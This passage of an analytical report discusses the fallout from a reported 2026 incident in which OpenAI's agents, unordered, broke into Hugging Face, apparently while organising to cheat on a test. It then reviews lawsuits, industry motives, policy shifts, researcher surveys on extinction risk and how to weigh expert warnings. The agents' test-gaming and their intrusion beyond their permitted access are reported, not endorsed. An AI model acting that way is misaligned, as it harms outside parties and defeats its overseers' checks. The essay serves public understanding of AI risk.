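OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, used the same phrase on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, and added that it "might be the last one we get". The phrase presents the break-in as a warning to everyone, which suits OpenAI because it would rather share the problem. When California sued, a company spokesman said that the state appeared to single OpenAI out over a challenge that every major laboratory had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

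In its complaint, the state dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", given what OpenAI knew about its models and its test environment. This is close to the sociotechnical account, which the state has a reason to prefer, since it is easier to blame a company for a choice it made than for something it didn't expect. Cotra had studied AI risk for years and was still surprised by much of what she found. Her surprise is compatible with the state's claim, because anyone could have foreseen that agents would cheat on a test, but few people expected hundreds of them to organise themselves to do it.

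In its lawsuit, the state seeks $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI, but a court might count violations differently and reach a much larger total. The state's demands for binding orders and the surrender of profits matter more.

Other critics distrusted the companies' alarm. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, noted that while Sam Altman was discussing a joint pause with rivals, OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company in that position gives up less by slowing down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that Amodei's concern was genuine but argued that all his proposals would benefit Anthropic. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic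 could withdraw its invitation to outside supervisors, whereas the law requires banks to admit them.

A leaked draft bill gave Karpf's suspicion some support. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Anthropic had been circulating the draft to lawmakers, and judges it much weaker than a bill already before Congress. The publicity theory fits Coxon less well. He gave up shares that would have vested two months later, according to Duncan's (2026) *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, an essay otherwise hostile to the AI safety movement.

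### The backlash against safety advocates

Coxon's resignation also set off a campaign against people who warn about AI. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 Twitter posts and identify dozens of accounts that promoted the attacks. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left" and criticising METR. All nine became much more common after 8 September.

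Johnston traced much of this activity to an overlapping group of accounts with ties to the White House, the AI industry and its political organisations. They included Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that pays for some of the industry's political advocacy, and two advocacy groups, Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is one of Leading the Future's main backers. His money therefore supported a group linked to the backlash while OpenAI's chief executive was talking about slowing down. Innovation Council Action does not have to name its donors, as Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* explains.

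Johnston's analysis shows who posted heavily, but it is weaker evidence of coordination. He chose accounts because they were promoting the attacks, so his sample cannot show what share of all critics had industry ties. One would also expect a sudden rise in attacks after a famous resignation if people simply disagreed with it. Johnston also found that some commentators with no known ties to the industry posted heavily, including a few on the left who regard fear of AI as hype.

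He also acknowledges that the safety side has plenty of money. Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, says it has raised $80 million, of which Anthropic gave $20 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* reports that the group has passed at least $5.5 million to election groups without naming the original donors.

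### Who changed position

The main parties to the dispute, OpenAI, Hugging Face, METR and the state of California, have conflicting interests, but all accept that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and that nobody at OpenAI ordered the attack. The evidence left little room for interpretation on these points.

Amodei says the evidence changed his mind. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but he now wants a slower pace because of AI's growing role in building better AI and the July attack. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, he still calls stopping development "both infeasible and undesirable". By then, Anthropic had let in outside evaluators, but it had also released a new model and was selling shares to the public.

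OpenAI's change required more resources, as the company estimates that its new monitoring uses computing power equal to about 20% of the work it monitors. In August, OpenAI insisted that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). That may be true, since OpenAI was also worried about Astra's abilities, but the gaps it closed were the ones the attack had exposed. By late September, it was also arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that safety documentation "should be required" before any leading company continues a major reinforcement learning run.

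The White House changed its position the most. In September President Trump called fears of AI taking over the world "a HOAX", in a post that Johnston quotes. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by early December a White House body called the SI Force had given leading developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors.

Proposals in Congress shifted as well. In June a draft by the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In December Congress was considering three bills, but none had become law. One was a revised version of Trahan and Obernolte's later FRONTIER Act. None of the three would override stronger state laws, and each would create a regulator able to block dangerous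 models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also require approval before release, and the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies.

It is less clear whether technical evidence caused these political changes. OpenAI disclosed the attack in July and METR published its findings on 26 August, but the greatest public alarm came after 8 September, when Coxon resigned without releasing any new technical result. Johnston cites polling suggesting that AI's importance to the public rose more in one week than in the whole previous year. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asked why this warning spread when so many others had not. One likely reason is that the July attack had made such warnings easier to believe. Coxon's decision to give up a job and a fortune also made a much better story than a long report on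 agents and graders.

Midterm elections fell between the summer's bills and December's, and advocacy groups were pressing for tougher rules. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published a letter with other groups telling senators that the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts made binding federal standards necessary. Opponents could reject that conclusion without disputing any fact in METR's report. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), for example, argues that fear of superintelligence is making AI more secretive and concentrating it in fewer hands.

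## What surveys and expert warnings can show

Both sides of the argument about AI risk cite surveys of AI researchers. In one survey, more than half put the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or something nearly as bad, at 10% or more. In another, only about 3% named existential risk as their biggest worry. Researchers answered both surveys in 2024, and both results can be true because the first measured how likely they thought such an outcome was, while the second measured what worried them most.

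### A probability and a worry

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran the first survey and posted its results in September 2026. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) writes in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that it covered 1,580 people who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics. Grace asked them about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which includes a future in which people survive but permanently lose control.

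In the second survey, reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a team at University College London asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let people answer in their own words. The team sorted 3,718 answers into 51 categories, assigning each answer to at most three. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%). Existential risk got 3.4%.

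A researcher might think that AI is certain to spread misinformation and has a 10% chance of causing extinction. That researcher would be in the majority in Grace's survey, but could name misinformation in UCL's survey and so not be among the 3%.

Some tension remains, because extinction would be so much worse than misinformation that anyone who fully believed in a 10% chance of extinction would have a strong reason to name it first. Some respondents may think extinction is far off, or may worry more about things they can influence. Others may not mean their numbers literally. AI Impacts' *FAQ* addresses the objection that people with little practice at estimating probabilities say 5% when they mean something far smaller, and acknowledges that the answers are only rough estimates.

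The 3% also depends on how the UCL team categorized the answers. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, points out in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that a larger group (4.0%) worried about control or alignment, meaning whether AI systems will pursue the goals people intend. Adding advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) brings the total to 12.0%, or less if some answers fall into several of these categories. This is more than malicious use alone, but merging categories enlarges the other worries too, and nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use.

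O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology". Their results show that researchers' worries are varied and mostly concern what people will do with AI. But 51% of respondents also agreed that AGI, which the survey left undefined, is inevitable, and this doesn't fit well with seeing AI as a normal technology.

Opinion may also have moved since 2024, when 87% of UCL's respondents thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Researchers who favour this policy can still disagree about the risk of extinction.

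### Who answered

Most of the people invited to each survey did not take part. AI Impacts describes the method of its 2023 survey and says its other surveys were very similar. In 2023 it invited about 20,000 authors from five leading conferences and a journal, and 15% took part. It criticises the UCL survey for a response rate of 4%, while O’Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%. The UCL team invited 99,516 authors, of whom 7,595 started the survey and 5,318 finished it, and analysed 4,260 responses. The rate is 7.6% if it counts everyone who started and 4.3% if it counts only those in the analysis. AI Impacts also objects that the team dropped a fifth of the completed surveys, but the UCL paper gives an ordinary reason for this, that the team kept only people who had ticked a consent form.

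Low response rates leave a lot of room for error. In 2023, half of AI Impacts' respondents gave extinction or disempowerment a chance of at least 5%. If 85% of those invited did not answer, the share of all invited researchers who held that view could be anywhere from 7.5% to 92.5%. The range for the UCL survey is even wider. Either result is informative only if the people who answered resemble those who did not.

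AI Impacts has the better evidence on this point. Its invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and it paid people to take part. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of machines smarter than people gave a median of 5%, the same as everyone else, so committed activists cannot have produced the figure. But the match also means that the figure may depend little on expertise.

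Some researchers did refuse to take the survey because of their opinions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to answer because many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. According to AI Impacts, about 15% of people who looked at the questions left without answering any. That is too few to overturn the result, unless many others guessed what the survey asked and never opened it.

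A self-selected audience can give a very different answer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey in which people attending a talk at Harvard answered nearly the same question. Their median answer was about 50%, compared with 5% for the researchers surveyed in 2023.

The wording of a question also greatly affects the answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) found that researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey a year before. When asked about automating every occupation, researchers gave an even chance by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so a 69-year gap makes little sense. The extinction question also came in several versions in 2023, with medians of 5% or 10%, so the 2024 figure is weak evidence that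 researchers had become more worried.

Experts also have trouble forecasting nearer events. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds by 2028. The American government put its export controls on Fable and Mythos in June 2026, shortly after the survey closed. Those models were already on sale, so the controls may not count as restricting a first release, and a single event cannot refute a 25% forecast. But the controls suggest that governments can move faster than the experts expected.

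Grace makes a more modest case for such surveys. She says people used to claim that nobody who worked in AI was worried about extinction, and her surveys refute that even if the exact percentages mean little.

An older poll had a more obvious problem with its sample. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a poll from 2012 and 2013 in which four groups of experts gave about a one-in-three chance that advanced machine intelligence would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, object that only 31% of those invited replied, and that about 68% of the replies came from people at the pollsters' own conferences. The makeup of the sample affected the estimates of risk more than the predicted dates. The median date for an even chance of human-level machines was 2040 in the group from conferences on AGI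 and 2050 in a group drawn from the most-cited AI researchers. But the conference group put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 24%, while the most-cited researchers put it at 8%.

### Beliefs about how technology changes

Fisher and Severini, of Georgetown University, argue more broadly that people who disagree about whether AGI will transform society disagree mostly about how technology changes over history, and much less about the technology itself. They call those who expect a transformation "transformationalists". Strong transformationalists think it is inevitable. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote in 1983 that nobody could yet predict how superhuman intelligence would arrive, but that this was "not important". Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who works at Google, sees a single pattern of accelerating progress from the Big Bang to the 2040s. Weak transformationalists,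 such as Bostrom, think a transformation is likely if current trends continue and superintelligence is possible. The "skeptics" have little in common except their doubt that AGI will transform society.

Three questions divide the camps: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone should try to predict, and whether progress will keep accelerating. Kurzweil accepts that any one technology follows an S-curve, growing quickly and then levelling off, but expects a new technology to take over each time. An S-curve has the formula

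y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

where L is the ceiling, k sets the speed of growth and t₀ is the halfway point. Early on, this is almost the same as exponential growth. A technology that has reached a tenth of its ceiling is only 10% below the exponential curve it started on, so two people can look at the same data and reasonably disagree about what comes next. The historian Henry Adams took the exponential view in the 1900s. He extrapolated from the growth of coal mining and expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

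Since Fisher and Severini published their argument in January 2025, AI systems have proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP. Anyone who doubted that a non-biological system could do original mathematics was wrong about the technology, though the proofs do not settle whether a machine can have a mind. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 AAAI members in which 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. They may still be right, since no system meets the stricter definitions of AGI, but scaling has got much further than many of its critics expected. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, writes that the idea of AI designing better AI was futuristic until recently but is now plausible because of what current systems can do. Technical evidence has therefore mattered more to the dispute than Fisher and Severini implied.

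Their thesis holds up better on the question of what AGI would do to society, because nobody can learn from a proof about matrices how governments or labour markets will respond. Conitzer thinks people still lack clear frameworks even for considering the likely outcomes of self-improving AI. Fisher and Severini also warned that belief in a coming transformation creates pressure to achieve it first. The UCL results fit this warning, since researchers who thought AGI inevitable were much more likely to want AI companies to develop it as quickly as possible.

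People can fear AI without being strong transformationalists, who, as Fisher and Severini say, have a great deal to prove. Homeowners buy fire insurance without believing that a fire is inevitable, and the weak version of transformationalism is likewise enough to justify precautions against AI.

### The review of 81 papers

Much of the academic writing about AI and existential risk is poor. For *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched two large databases in September 2024 and narrowed 188 unique articles on the subject to 81 peer-reviewed papers. They found many bold claims with little support, including speculative calculations of when a catastrophe would become unavoidable. A considerable share of the papers defined dangerous AI by inner states such as consciousness, and one predicted that AI would develop motives as it became aware of its own mortality. Few papers considered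 infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies.

Bareis and colleagues want researchers to focus less on the worst possible outcome and more on the conditions it would require. That is good advice, and the incidents of 2026 support it. Investigators could establish that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face without deciding whether the agents were conscious, but it mattered very much what the agents could access and who was monitoring them.

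The review is a weaker test of whether existential risk is real, because a conclusion can be true even when the arguments for it are bad. Bareis and colleagues also searched for phrases such as "existential risk" and "rogue AI", so they would miss a technical paper about models evading their monitors if the paper used none of these phrases. They chose their databases because they expected indexed journals to hold authors to a high standard of argument, but their findings contradict that expectation. They also observe that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate, so a review of journal articles leaves out much of the writing that has persuaded people.

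### When the source of a claim matters

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said that he thought of benzene's ring structure after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. Chemists accepted the ring because it explained which compounds they could make from benzene, so the dream did not count against it. Arguments about AI often make this mistake. Fisher and Severini quote Andreessen dismissing pessimists as "naive ideologues" or "self-interested opportunists". They also note that Hinton, who fears that AI could destroy humanity, has attributed his worry to being "mildly depressed", but neither remark helps anyone judge whether he is right.

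Where a claim comes from matters when listeners cannot check the reasons for it and have to rely on the speaker. It matters a great deal for a weapons test that outsiders cannot repeat, but not for a computer-checked proof. An expert's estimate that AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction is more like the weapons test, because much of it rests on personal judgement. How much the estimate should change a listener's mind depends on how likely the expert would have been to give it even if the danger were not real.

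### Counting the warnings

Probability theory makes this precise. The odds of something are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false. After a warning,

new odds = old odds × (chance of the warning if the danger is real) / (chance of the warning if it is not)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that some danger is real, which is odds of 1 to 9. An independent expert would give a warning 60% of the time if the danger were real and 20% of the time if it were not, so the warning multiplies the odds by 3. An expert who gains from alarm would warn 90% of the time if the danger were real and 60% of the time if it were not, so that warning multiplies the odds by only 1.5. If five people give the same warning, but four of them learned it from the fifth and would have repeated it whether or not the danger was real, the five warnings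 together count only as much as the one from the person who looked at the evidence.

| Evidence | Multiplies the odds by | Belief in the danger afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One independent expert | 3 | 25% |
| One interested expert | 1.5 | 14% |
| Five people, four of them repeating the fifth | 3 | 25% |
| All seven of these people | 13.5 | 60% |
| Five independent experts, for comparison | 243 | 96% |

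A listener who mistook the five for independent experts would raise their belief from 10% to 96%, when the evidence justified only 25%. Real cases usually fall between these two. If each of the other four had also checked the evidence a little, enough to multiply the odds by 1.2, the listener's belief would rise to 41%.

*The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports a September warning from Hinton, Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development. The signatures show that concern is widespread inside the companies, but they don't represent 1,386 separate investigations, because colleagues read the same papers,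 hear the same arguments and can see who else has signed.

In the Institute for Security and Technology's survey of national security professionals, *AI and the Future of National Security*, 40% saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing 10 million people or more by 2050. Most such professionals probably rely on AI researchers for their view of the technology, so they add little independent evidence about it, though they know more than AI researchers about wars and governments. Another problem is that, according to the same organization's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the survey had support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of AI.

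Reassurances also count for less when they come from people with an interest in giving them. Suppose that someone who is paid to build AI would call it safe 90% of the time if it were safe and 60% of the time if it were dangerous. Someone who hears that reassurance should multiply their odds of danger by two-thirds, which lowers a 10% probability to 6.9%. If an independent expert would call AI safe 60% of the time if it were safe and 20% of the time if it were dangerous, the same reassurance from them would lower the probability to 3.6%. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, says he is not worried, but Alexander notes that he runs a $3 billion AI company. People who are paid to criticise AI also have interests. A researcher funded to study biased software has some reason to call extinction a distraction, whether or not that is true.

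A warning from an expert who stands to gain from giving it should count for less, but it is still evidence of danger if the expert would be more likely to give it when the danger was real than when it was not. Testimony against the speaker's own interest can be stronger evidence than an independent opinion. If a company's employee would resign in protest 6% of the time when the danger was real and 1% of the time when it was not, a resignation should raise an observer's estimate of the probability that the danger is real from 10% to 40%.

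That figure holds only if the listener was already watching that particular employee. Among a thousand employees, about ten would resign even if there were no danger, and newspapers would report on them and not on the 990 who stayed. The best reason to run surveys is that they also count people who had no plan to speak publicly.

### Is concern about safety a corporate plot?

Critics of the companies' warnings have said that talk of extinction makes products sound powerful, distracts from harms AI already causes, or helps large firms win rules that shut out small ones. Alexander calls all these stories "clearly false" in his October 2026 essay. He argues that experts outside the companies are just as concerned as those inside, that the companies' leaders held these fears before they had companies, and that the alleged plots would be "incredibly dumb".

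Alexander supports the first point by citing Grace's survey, Hinton, Bengio and several people who left AI companies. One of them, Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who left OpenAI in 2021, now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). The UCL survey also supports Alexander. Karanam reports that about the same share of researchers named existential risk in universities as in industry. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in firms were more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI, so if companies are using alarm as a sales strategy, their own researchers have not adopted it.

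The people Alexander cites, however, are less independent than he suggests. He says that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton worked at Google for ten years before leaving in 2023 to speak freely. Christiano and Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI employee on the list, belong to a community that shares its arguments and gets much of its money from one donor. Alexander himself helped Kokotajlo write the *AI 2027* scenario. This does not suggest that any of them is insincere, but it does mean that the long list contains fewer separate judgements than it appears to.

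His evidence about the companies' leaders is strong. In October 2013 Dario Amodei, who was not then working in technology, joined Yudkowsky and others in discussing the danger of superintelligence. The record of the discussion is 62 pages long. In a 2017 podcast, while working at OpenAI, he talked about getting AI developers to cooperate on safety. Anthropic did not exist at either time, so Amodei cannot have invented these fears to sell its shares.

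Money helped determine whose fears about AI became prominent, even if nobody invented a fear. Among the people who feared AI in 2013, some thought careful people should build it first and others thought nobody should build it. Investors could make money from the first group, so its members now run companies and have a wide audience. Their fear can be completely sincere, but that does not guarantee that the remedies they propose are disinterested, as Karpf argued about Amodei's proposals.

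Alexander is right that warning people about your own product looks like bad business. It invites regulation and gives anyone who sues the company evidence that it knew about the risk. But a company may risk little by calling for restraint if it does not expect to have to follow through. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, argues that the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. In that case, a chief executive can ask for one, continue as before and blame the competition. Stopping a training run, or giving up shares as Coxon did, is therefore better evidence of conviction than a statement. Alexander refutes the claim that the companies made up the danger, but their interests may still affect which warnings and remedies the public hears about.

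### The certainty trough

Donald MacKenzie's study of nuclear missiles suggests that people's confidence also depends on how close they are to the work. The engineers who built and tested guidance systems knew how much judgement went into the accuracy figures, and had some doubts about them. People who were committed to the missiles but did not produce the figures trusted them most. Those who distrusted the whole enterprise, or were committed to a rival weapon such as the bomber, doubted them most. Uncertainty was therefore lowest at a middle distance from the work, and MacKenzie called this dip the "certainty trough".

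O'Donovan and colleagues expected AI to follow this pattern and conclude that it does, with more uncertainty among the researchers closest to the technology. Their survey only weakly supports that conclusion. It shows that researchers worry about many different things, but that doesn't mean they are uncertain, since people can disagree widely while each feels sure. They also compared researchers with the British public, whereas the people in MacKenzie's trough were a technology's committed supporters. For AI, those might be investors or executives who have just bought it for their firms.

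Insiders differ in how certain they sound. *Pacing the Frontier* calls it "hard to predict" how much automated research would speed up AI, as MacKenzie would expect of people close to the work. But Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who signed it, writes of "the coming intelligence explosion" as if it were settled. Many insiders also own shares in their companies, so they are both makers and committed supporters. Missile engineers could often trace an error to a particular gyroscope, but AI developers can seldom explain a model's behaviour so precisely. Working on a model may therefore teach them less about its limits.

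AI fits MacKenzie's pattern better if the claim in doubt is that a company's safeguards work. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, have reportedly had doubts about releasing their companies' strongest models. Investors such as Andreessen have been much more confident about AI, while critics outside the industry distrust the companies' assurances. But these groups were not answering the same question. A proper test would ask the staff who test a model, the businesses that buy it and its outside critics to estimate, as a range, the chance that it will escape its monitoring within a year. If the pattern holds, the businesses will give lower figures and narrower ranges than the staff.
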